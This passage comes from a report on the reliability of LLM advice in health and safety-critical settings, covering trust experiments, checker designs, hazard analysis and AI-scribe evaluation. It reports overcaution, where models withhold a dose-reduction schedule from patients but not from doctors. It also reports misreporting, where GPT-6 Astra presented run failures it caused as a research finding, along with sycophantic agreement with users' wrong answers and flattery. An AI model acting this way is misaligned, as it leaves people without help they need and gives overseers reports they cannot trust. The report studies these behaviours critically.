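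To see how general this was, Gringras listed the important actions that each answer should cover and marked those likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving a schedule for reducing a dose. Five models covered 82.0% of the marked actions when answering doctors and 68.9% when answering patients, a gap of 13.1 percentage points. On the remaining actions, such as confirming that stopping suddenly is dangerous, the gap was only 1.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The answers to patients were therefore worse mainly on the kind of information that developers train models to be careful with.

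It is less clear that the asker's expertise causes the gap, because the paired questions also differed in vocabulary, in the exact request, and in at least one clinical detail. The doctor's version also implied that a professional would supervise the treatment. Gringras tried to separate these influences by adding two more askers, an informed layperson and a professional from outside medicine, but the results did not identify the cause. Which model withholds most also depends on which model marks the answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 marked them, its own answers showed the largest gap. When Gemini 3 Flash marked them, Claude's gap nearly disappeared and Meta's Llama 4 had the largest. Gringras also chose the scenarios to provoke this conflict, so the percentages don't show how models answer ordinary health questions.

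Some difference between the two answers is reasonable. A psychiatrist can examine the patient, prescribe more tablets and step in if something goes wrong. According to Gringras's own model answer, ten days is too short to come off the drug safely. But someone who cannot find a prescriber may reduce the dose alone, with or without a schedule.

Claude at least stated that it would not provide a schedule, so the patient knew what was missing. An omission the chatbot doesn't mention is much harder to deal with. Even the two AI judges, who had a model answer to compare against, often disagreed about omissions. Of the 551 answers in which Claude found a potentially harmful omission, Gemini found none in 477, largely because its marking scheme was lenient towards answers that referred the patient to help they could reach. A patient who has only the chatbot's answer therefore has little chance of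 noticing an omission.

### Confident words and a warm manner

People who can't check an adviser's claims often judge them by how the adviser states them. This works fairly well with human advisers, who tend to hesitate when they are guessing, but an LLM's wording is a much weaker clue to whether its answer is right.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and say in words how sure they were. About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near certainty were wrong (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). For two Llama models, the share was 39% and 49%, and their confident answers were no more accurate than their hesitant ones. Newer models are better calibrated, but a user still can't tell from a phrase like "it's definitely" whether a particular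 answer is wrong.

Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied heavily on confident openings in every language. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation, presumably because polite Japanese is full of hedges. The extra hedging may therefore not protect Japanese speakers, and developers can't add "I think" in every language and expect the same caution. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people rely most on plain statements, with no phrase expressing confidence or doubt, and models usually write plain statements unless someone asks them to say how confident they are.

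Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warmer models' error rates were higher by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions.

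The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." People who ask about a lump or an eviction notice are often upset and may well already have an answer in mind, so both conditions are common in the questions that matter most.

Two of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold style, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the warmth caused the errors, not the extra training. Instructing a model to be warm without retraining it had a smaller and less consistent effect. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, and a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. The study doesn't show that a friendly chatbot has to be inaccurate, since the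 models date from 2024 and a company can train for warmth and accuracy together.

Who appears to be giving the advice also matters, even when the advice is the same. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed mock-ups of four chatbots to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, women who have some training but often wait a long time for expert advice. The chatbots gave the same information in different voices. One was neutral, one reported what most local health workers do, one told stories about a fellow worker, and one spoke for the health department. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong, and the women had to decide whether to follow each piece.

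| Voice of the chatbot | Wrong advice followed, routine questions | Wrong advice followed, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 56% | 53% |
| What most workers do | 57% | 80% |
| A fellow worker's story | 90% | 100% |
| Health department | 9% | 7% |

The women followed about 90% of the health department's correct advice, so they were not just disobeying it. Several said the official tone made them slow down and compare the answer with their training. When the chatbot told a story about a colleague, the women treated the story as the evidence. One woman accepted a false vaccination rule she had never heard before because the chatbot said another worker had given the same advice.

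Most of the women nevertheless preferred the storytelling chatbot, which won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the health department's chatbot won 11. A company choosing between the chatbots by user preference would therefore have chosen the one that misled users most.

Each percentage in the table is based on only about 10 to 20 decisions, and the women saw pictures of a chat instead of using a chatbot. An official voice might also do harm elsewhere. The women could compare the advice with their training, but a parent with no training might simply obey it.

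### Learning whom to trust

People can learn from a chatbot's errors how far to trust it, but only if they notice them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds of the chatbot users among them had noticed a hallucination. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some said they trusted a chatbot less when more was at stake. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

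Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this kind of learning in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, getting about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

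The adviser was an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
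|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, LLM adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: participant sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation became warier of the bad adviser. Those who did not learn it trusted a consistently wrong adviser about as much as a consistently right one. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

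At the end of the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer against something the participant correctly and confidently believed. It persuaded 67% of the participants whose trust it had earned to give up that belief. A good record is a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but it also makes people more likely to accept the adviser's mistakes.

Trust started high and fell only when people learned that the adviser was wrong, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out cautious and gain trust. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants ended up agreeing with the LLM in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. Of those who talked to the LLM, 94% recognised it as an AI, so the higher agreement was not due to people mistaking it for a person. Of those who talked to a human adviser, 53% wrongly thought that they were talking to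 an AI.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion, but those who started out confident of the right answer were. Across the experiments, an LLM arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood when the participant was initially 90% confident. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People mostly consult chatbots when they are unsure, so they usually have little of this protection. Confidence was not a safe guide either, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Flattery in the LLM's first message was also associated with successful persuasion, although the study can't show that flattery caused it.

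The experiments exaggerate some of the danger. Ordinary chatbots aren't wrong every time or instructed to deceive their users, and participants had no money or health at stake. All the participants without feedback were students at one American university. Five short conversations may also teach people less than months of use, though months of use only help if people find out when the answers were wrong.

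In health, law and finance, non-experts can rarely judge advice by its results. Most minor illnesses get better by themselves, so useless advice appears to work. A man who ate bromide after consulting ChatGPT noticed acne, tiredness and poor sleep, but he suspected his neighbour of poisoning him. A badly worded will may cause no trouble until after its author dies, and a tenant who loses a case may never learn that a chatbot left out the best defence. An investor in an overpriced fund may still make money and never find out what a cheaper one would have earned. Even when something clearly goes wrong, the advice is only one of many possible causes.

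### When there is no better adviser

The strongest counterargument is that many people have nobody better to ask. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but that disclaimer does not improve anyone's access to a doctor. A fair assessment would compare using these tools with whatever the person would otherwise have done.

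Friends are not obviously better advisers than LLMs. In the fourth experiment, the human advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue for a given answer. Even when that answer was right, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Their one advantage was that they persuaded fewer people when they were wrong. In the final conversations, the human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for the LLM. Search engines have their own weaknesses, as the test with foreign propaganda showed.

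Lay people can also gain from advice they cannot judge. Across the first four conversations of that experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 50% to 69%. These figures combine conversations with LLM and human advisers, who were right about three quarters of the time. Jones and colleagues also cite work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an LLM reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Neither result concerns anyone's health or legal case.

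The persuasion rates make it possible to estimate when asking is worthwhile. Let q be the share of disagreements with the user in which the LLM is right. The user gains from asking if the corrected mistakes outnumber the new ones:

0.78 × q > 0.63 × (1 − q)

This is true if q is above about 45%. A good chatbot should easily exceed that on everyday questions, so most people who ask it about a cold or a parking fine are probably better off, even if they can't tell good answers from bad. But if one new mistake does as much harm as ten corrections do good, as might happen with a drug dose, the right-hand side is ten times larger and q has to be above 89%. The rates come from quiz questions, so the exact thresholds mean little, but they do show why a chatbot can be useful for general advice and still be a poor choice for critical tasks.

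What someone would have done without the answer also differs from person to person. Suppose two people with the same severe asthma attack are both told to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". The answer endangers one of them because she would otherwise have gone straight to the emergency department. The other would have waited a week, so she gets help sooner. The triage tests involved no real patients, so they can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

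For people who have no one else to ask, the most useful answer may be one that leads to a person who can help. The patient with ten days of alprazolam left couldn't judge whether a schedule for reducing the dose was safe. Claude's suggestion to ask a pharmacist or the retired psychiatrist's office about a temporary prescription was easier to check, because the patient could test it with a phone call.

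## System designs that contain a wrong output

Many people who read an LLM's answer cannot judge it, and experts who review its work miss some errors. An organisation that still wants to use an LLM can design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does little harm. How well this works depends on where the system uses the model and on what can prevent a wrong output from causing damage.

### Advice for power stations and waterworks

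In December 2025, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and eight other government agencies published joint advice for companies that run critical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in *operational technology*, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals. CISA's foreign partners came from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

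Engineers often divide such systems into layers with the Purdue model, which starts at the physical equipment and ends at head office.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers for single machines | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Predictive models that warn operators of failing equipment |
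| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | LLMs and agents that improve workflows or analyse data from the plant |

CISA and its partners describe common practice, not a rule, when they say that LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5 while the lower levels mostly use models that predict from sensor data. They are much firmer that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because LLMs hallucinate and can give operators false information. This is the agencies' shared expert judgement. They give no failure rate to support it, and compliance is voluntary.

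An LLM used only at the business level can still affect safety. For example, an LLM at head office might summarise inspection reports and leave out a corroded valve, so nobody schedules the repair and the valve fails. This can happen even if the model never touches the control system or makes a decision.

The agencies therefore also ask for ways to contain failures. Operators should set thresholds for performance and safety, and return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls below them. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. Companies should limit AI's control of equipment without a person involved, since problems can get worse before anyone notices. The NSA, the American intelligence agency that co-wrote the document, summarised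 the general rule as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

The document gives a fictional example of an AI system that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk it lists is that the company replaces equipment too early, which costs money but hurts nobody. If the company has kept its ordinary inspections, a missed failure would also leave it no worse off than it was without the system. A missed failure becomes much more serious if the company has cancelled those inspections to save money.

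### An unreliable generator with a reliable checker

An LLM can be wrong most of the time and still be safe to use if something reliable checks each output first. Suppose each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of being correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof and rejects every wrong one. After 500 attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the failures have only used computer time. Without the checker, someone who picked one of the 500 attempts at random would have a 1% chance of being right.

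Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, is very nearly such a checker. A person or machine writes every step of a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on how the step was found or how convincing it sounds.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If a table has a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, its *determinant* is ad − bc and its *permanent* is ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the two differ only in their signs for larger tables too. Yet the determinant is quick to compute and the permanent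 is not. The proofs establish that any method that computes the permanent using additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier and larger project, in which Claude spent 11 days writing a Lean proof of that theorem with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is too many lines for anyone to review as a doctor reviews a note, but no one has to because Lean has checked them.

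Lean does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article on the two proofs, points out that an author can leave out a premise or change a definition, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, because a reader who knows Lean can quickly compare that with the formal version.

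VP ≠ VNP takes more care because its statement rests on several technical definitions. The title of Anthropic's paper describes a proof "over every field", where a field is a number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A proof for those fields has to use a different formula. A Lean theorem that left those fields out would still pass the check, but it would prove less than the title states. Only someone who reads the statement and its definitions can rule this out.

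The same division of labour applies to Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. Lean has checked the proofs, which contain none of the placeholders it allows for missing steps, but Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals. People therefore need to read only the statements rather than the whole proofs.

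### Why a clinical summary has no such checker

Lean can check a proof because logicians have defined exactly what counts as a valid step. Nobody has an exact rule for which facts in a four-page hospital letter matter to a family doctor, and two good doctors may disagree.

Software can check parts of a summary. The London patient's summary gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City, which a lookup in a list of real hospitals would have rejected. Searching the letter for the word "diabetes" might well have exposed the false diagnosis. But that search would miss the same error if the letter said "no sign of diabetes", because the word would still be there.

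Omissions are harder to catch. A program can use a list of drugs to find every drug name in the letter and require each one to appear in the summary. It can't do the same for "she lives alone and has stopped cooking", which may be the most important sentence in the letter.

Partial checks also become weaker if the software tries again after each rejection. Suppose that, on difficult letters, only 20% of drafts are right, and that the checker accepts all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones. If the software keeps generating drafts until one passes, about 29% of the summaries that reach the practice will be wrong. This is far better than the 80% without a checker, but the checker will have approved all of those wrong summaries. With Lean, a developer can allow unlimited attempts, because wrong proofs never get through.

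### Limits, sensors and fallbacks

A designer can limit the effects of a wrong output even when nothing can establish whether the output is right. For example, an LLM might recommend how much chlorine a waterworks should add, with a controller that accepts only values between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre. If the model recommends 20, the controller rejects it. This rule is simple enough for an engineer to test thoroughly, and it works regardless of what caused the model's mistake.

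But if the water needs 1.8 milligrams and the model recommends 0.6, the value passes. A limit blocks only extreme errors, and LLMs tend to produce plausible ones. A narrower range would catch more of them, but it would also block correct recommendations on unusual days, when the right dose may matter most.

A sensor that measures the chlorine in the treated water can catch the remaining error, because its reading doesn't depend on the model's text. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI output with temperature, vibration or voltage readings, or with their own senses. The sensor has to be independent of the data the model used. If the model based its recommendation on a faulty chlorine meter, checking with the same meter will confirm the mistake.

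Medicine has a few such sensors. A blood test can contradict a false diabetes diagnosis, and in London a nurse questioned one at a patient's routine blood test. But no instrument measures whether a patient said she was allergic to penicillin. For most of a clinical note, the closest thing to a sensor is the recording or the patient.

A fallback takes over when a check fails. For a hospital letter, a member of staff reads the original, so the practice has to keep the letter and have someone with time to read it. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A practice that has reassigned the staff who used to read letters has no working fallback, even if its written procedures include one.

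A fallback also needs a safe state to return to. An unfinished summary can wait a few hours and many pumps can stop for an hour, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop while someone checks whether the last instruction was sensible.

### A second model as the checker

A second LLM can read both the letter and the summary and look for errors that no fixed rule would catch, including omissions. It costs little and never gets tired. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error and the second model misses 10% of those errors. If its misses have nothing to do with what made the first model fail, the share of summaries that still contain an undetected error is

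0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%

That would be a tenfold improvement. However, two models may make the same mistakes because they have learned from much of the same text. Let s be the share of the first model's errors that fall into a shared blind spot, where the checker catches nothing. The checker misses 10% of the rest, so the remaining error rate is

0.02 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.10)

| Share of errors in a shared blind spot | Summaries with an undetected error |
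|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.38% |
| 25% | 0.65% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 2% |

If the checker shares half of the first model's blind spots, more than half of the errors get through. Adding a second checker with the same blind spots only reduces the rate of undetected errors from 1.1% to 1.01%. If the checkers missed errors independently, two of them would reduce the rate to 0.02%.

A supplier can easily overlook a blind spot that the checker shares with the first model. In a test, the checker may catch 90% of the errors that people plant in good summaries, because these are not the errors that the first model tends to make. If the shared blind spot hides half of the first model's real errors and the checker catches 90% of the rest, it would catch only 45% in use. A fair test needs real errors from the first model, which somebody has to find without the checker's help.

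False alarms matter as well. Of 1,000 summaries, 20 are wrong, and a checker without shared blind spots flags 18 of those. If it also flags 5% of the 980 good ones, staff receive 49 false alarms and must check 67 summaries to find the 18 bad ones. That is still much less work than reading all 1,000 letters, but the agencies are right to advise operators to compare the expected false alarms with the number of real problems.

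Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its daily work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Work below that standard needs a critical reader, and the model that produced it may also be a poor judge of it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on text length too low. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A second model given only the final report might well have accepted this finding. A fixed rule that halts the experiment when more than 5% of runs return no answer would have caught the error. This is a single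 case from research, not medicine, but it is a reason not to let a model approve its own summaries.

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, produced by different companies' models, show that agreement is much weaker evidence than a check. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ in several key steps. The models' agreement was therefore only partly independent evidence, but this did not matter because each proof came with a formal version that Lean could check. When two models agree on a clinical summary, their agreement may be the only evidence that the summary is correct.

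### Finding the hazards before they happen

Limits, sensors and checkers help only against failures that somebody has thought of. To find more possible failures, safety engineers can use Nancy Leveson's *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). STPA is based on the observation that accidents in complex systems often happen even though every component works as designed, because the components interact unsafely.

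The analysis has four steps. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to a loss. Next, they map who or what controls each part of the process. Finally, they ask how each control action could be unsafe and turn each answer into a constraint the system must meet.

In a practice that uses an LLM to summarise hospital letters, one loss would be a patient getting the wrong treatment, and one hazard would be a record that contains a false diagnosis or lacks a true one. A control action would be a member of staff saving the summary to the record. The table applies the method's four questions to that action. The third example happened in London, and the others are invented.

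| How the action can be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it | A summary waits in a queue, and the record lacks a new medicine | The software alerts a named person after one working day |
| Someone does it when they should not | A clerk saves a summary with an invented diagnosis | The software saves a diagnosis only after someone has marked it in the letter |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | A clerk starts to correct a summary, gets distracted and saves the original version | Once a correction has begun, the software cannot save the original |
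| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The system saves the summary of page one and loses the other pages | The software compares the pages it has summarised with the pages it received |

Only the second row is mainly about hallucination. A more accurate model would have made the London error less likely, but the constraint in the third row would have stopped it even with a poor model. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) also uses STPA to look for risks in both how an LLM behaves and how people work with it. They propose better validation and training for engineers, and add that researchers still need to find out how well such measures work in practice.

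STPA, a hazard analysis method, is slow and tedious, so engineers have begun to let LLMs draft the analyses. An LLM that overlooks a hazard is itself a hazard, so in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own drafting tool. One hazard they found was that the tool could email a report with known errors unresolved. They added a gate that blocks the email and the PDF until the automatic checks find no errors or an engineer overrides them with a written reason, which the tool stores. The engineer can always read a draft that fails the checks, because otherwise nobody could repair it.

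The tool also makes some omissions visible. For every control action, it creates four empty slots, one for each question, and the LLM has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why the question does not apply. Five controllers with four actions each would produce 80 slots. This is sensible because the model might otherwise stop after listing ten unsafe actions. But the LLM also lists the controllers, without slots to fill, so if it leaves out the night nurse, the tool creates no questions about that nurse's actions.

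The tool's automatic checks are similarly limited. They detect patterns in the text, such as vague requirements like "the system should be safe" or missing links between a hazard and its constraint, so a constraint that is precise but wrong would pass.

Tetteh and colleagues also had several models analyse the same system and compared the results. At first the comparison showed total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words worked better but still missed many paraphrases. So even a simple vote between models needs a way to tell when two answers mean the same thing.

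When a strong pair of models analysed the tool's own design, they recovered all eight safety rules for the machinery around the LLM, while a weaker pair recovered three. This result and the poor risk ratings in *SAFARI* suggest that engineers should treat an LLM's hazard list as a source of extra ideas, not as the finished analysis.

### Prohibition or bounded use

Some engineers think no arrangement of checks is good enough yet. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings calls for a ban on generative AI in weapons and all other safety-critical systems until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have proper facilities for real-world testing.

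The argument is roughly that generative models make things up, and nobody can say when. Critical situations are often unfamiliar and missing a lot of information, so a component that adds false information makes them worse. Human supervision is a weak remedy, because operators who face many false reports under time pressure become overloaded and start to accept whatever the machine recommends. In a weapon, there may be no time for supervision at all.

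Cummings also compares how long military drones and generative AI had to mature. Drones had 30 years of research and development before they were first deployed in 1995, and engineers learned their weaknesses through long series of tests. Generative AI went from its first research paper to a commercial product in about six years, with no military testing phase.

Much of the paper's evidence on LLMs concerns GPT-4, including a finding that it planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts, and is of little use for judging current models. But the argument depends on failures being unpredictable rather than on those figures, and failures remain unpredictable even though average performance has improved.

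Cummings reports that self-driving cars caused about twice as many accidents by braking for objects that did not exist as by failing to detect real ones. Developers learned how common this "phantom braking" was only after the cars were on real roads. Cummings acknowledges that this supports the opposing view, since such systems cannot mature without exposure to the real world, and in response proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and large test ranges where failures hurt nobody.

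Organisations can test software for slower tasks on real cases without relying on its output. For example, a medical practice can run summarising software for three months on letters that its staff also read in full, and act only on what the staff write. This would work much less well for a weapon, because attacks are rare and enemies adapt.

The proposed ban is also very broad. Cummings defines a safety-critical system as one that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death, and puts medical transcription in the high-risk zone. Taken literally, the ban would prohibit AI scribes, even for doctors who would otherwise write worse notes late in the evening. It would also prohibit a tool for drafting hazard analyses, even if the tool only added ideas to a list that engineers had already completed.

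A system can be safe even if nobody can predict when its LLM will hallucinate, as long as something can catch or limit an error before the harm becomes irreversible. Nobody can predict which of an LLM's attempts at a proof will fail, but Lean makes the failures harmless by checking each proof. People's mistakes are unpredictable too, which is why hospitals and airlines have procedures to catch them. The case for prohibition is strong for a weapon that fires within seconds on information nobody can verify, because that leaves almost no chance to catch an error. A hospital letter that stays on file and can wait until tomorrow leaves much more time to find and correct one. The nine agencies make a similar distinction when they advise against LLMs for safety decisions but accept them for other work in the same companies.

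One practical advantage of a ban is that anyone can see whether an organisation is keeping to it. Safeguards can disappear one at a time. Staff might stop comparing summaries with letters because they rarely find an error. The supplier might replace the checker with a cheaper version of the model that writes the summaries, and someone might disable an alarm that goes off too often. Each change may look reasonable to the person who makes it, but after a few years the LLM may be making safety decisions that nobody agreed to let it make.

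## What evaluation and disclosure such uses need

Safeguards can disappear one at a time, so an organisation that uses an LLM in a critical task has to test the whole system before launch and after every change. Buyers and users then need to learn the results in a form they can act on. Current rules cover some of this, but they leave gaps where LLMs are most likely to fail.

### A test plan for an AI scribe

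Suppose 40 doctors' practices want to buy an AI scribe together. The table lists what they should do and the failure each step would expose.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | What the practices would do |
|---|---|---|
| Test the real workflow | The draft is right, but the software puts part of it in the wrong place | Follow test consultations from the microphone to the saved record and the referral letter |
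| Repeat each test | A note is right once and wrong the next time | Run every recording five times |
| Vary the input | A small change turns a right note into a wrong one | Have actors repeat some consultations with other accents, other wording or a relative in the room |
| Score by severity | A good average hides a few dangerous notes | Count wrong drugs and allergies separately from clumsy sentences |
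| Test with real users | Doctors sign notes without noticing errors | Count the errors that remain after doctors have reviewed the drafts |
| Set minimum pass marks | Price or convenience outweighs poor accuracy | Reject any scribe that fails on severe errors, whatever its other scores |
| Hold live demonstrations | The supplier submits the best of several attempts | Watch the scribe process recordings it has not met before |
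| Monitor | Errors become more common, or reviewers less careful | Compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings |
| Re-test after updates | The results describe a product that no longer exists | Run the recordings again before the new version goes live |

The evaluation mostly takes clinicians' time. Suppose the practices collect 300 recorded consultations, with the patients' permission. A clinician listens to each one and lists what a good note must contain, which takes 125 hours at 25 minutes each. The scribe then writes five notes from each recording, and marking those 1,500 notes at five minutes each takes another 125 hours. The total is 250 hours, or a little over six hours per practice.

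The practices learn less from five runs of one recording than from five different consultations, but repeated runs can expose errors that occur only some of the time. If a scribe gets a drug wrong in a fifth of its runs, one run has a 20% chance of exposing the error and five runs have a 67% chance. A supplier that runs the recordings in private, as Ontario's bidders did, can hide such errors by submitting the best of several attempts. Even if 30% of a scribe's notes contain a serious error, five independent attempts will produce at least one note without a serious error 99.8% of the time.

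The test with real users measures the doctor and the scribe together. The practices could book actors as patients, let the scribe draft the notes, and have doctors review them at the end of an ordinary clinic. If the drafts contain 40 serious errors and the signed notes still contain 15, the doctors caught 62.5%. The test should use errors the scribe made, not planted ones.

### Severity and pass marks

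One scribe might make 60 minor errors and no severe ones in the 1,500 notes, while another makes 30 minor and 3 severe. The second makes fewer errors in total, but most doctors would prefer the first. A buyer can see this difference only if someone has graded each error by the harm it could do.

In NOHARM, three physicians rated the possible actions in each case, which is slow and expensive. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five LLMs as graders instead. Each LLM scored a medical answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and unnecessary cost. The system took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and called the answer critical if any median reached 0.4. It called 13.4% of the answers to one set of medical exam questions critical, compared with 2.9% of the answers to questions about biomedical research.

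Taking the median score limits the influence of a single outlying judge. One judge gave scores for social harm that were about twice the group average, and another gave scores for false information that were 40% of the group average. But the median is still wrong if three of the five judges make the same mistake, and one of the five was the model that wrote the answers. A system like this might help clinicians decide which notes to read first, once somebody has compared its grades with theirs, but it can't yet replace them in deciding whether a scribe passes.

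Buyers should set the pass marks before they see any results, because it is tempting to relax a limit that their preferred system has just missed. The result should then be a claim about one version of the system under stated conditions, with an expiry date.

### Monitoring and updates

A small monthly audit will usually miss rare severe errors. If 1 note in 200 contains one, the chance that a random sample of 50 notes contains none is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. The practices should therefore combine their results over many months, and start a new count when the supplier changes the product.

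They can also use software to list every change doctors make to the drafts. This costs almost nothing, but it reveals only the errors doctors noticed. If the number of changes halves in a year, either the scribe has improved or the doctors have stopped reading closely, and they can tell which only by auditing the drafts against the recordings.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could detect missing content in chatbots' answers to patients. Three LLMs assessed the answers using several marking schemes, and their results were compared with clinicians' judgements of whether each answer was complete. The LLMs scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at distinguishing complete from incomplete answers, where guessing would score 0.5. If clinicians had used the LLMs' results to choose which answers to review, they would have had to read at least 90%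 of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, which is about the same as choosing at random.

Even when an LLM and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer, the clinician listed advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen as missing, while the LLM listed a mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

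The three models (Llama 3.3, the medical model OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini) were not the strongest available. For the larger of the two collections of answers, another LLM, GPT-4.1, made the reference judgements using criteria that clinicians had written. Checking a scribe should also be easier, because the judge can compare the note with a transcript and doesn't have to know what good advice would include. A supplier that relies on an LLM for this ought to measure how many real omissions it finds. Until the supplier has done so, the practices need clinicians to read a sample of the notes.

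Re-testing after an update takes less work than the first test because the practices already have the recordings and the lists of required content. They only need to mark the new notes, which takes about 125 hours. They should withhold the recordings from the supplier and replace some of them each time. Otherwise, the supplier could adjust the scribe to do well on those 300 consultations.

### What the rules in England require

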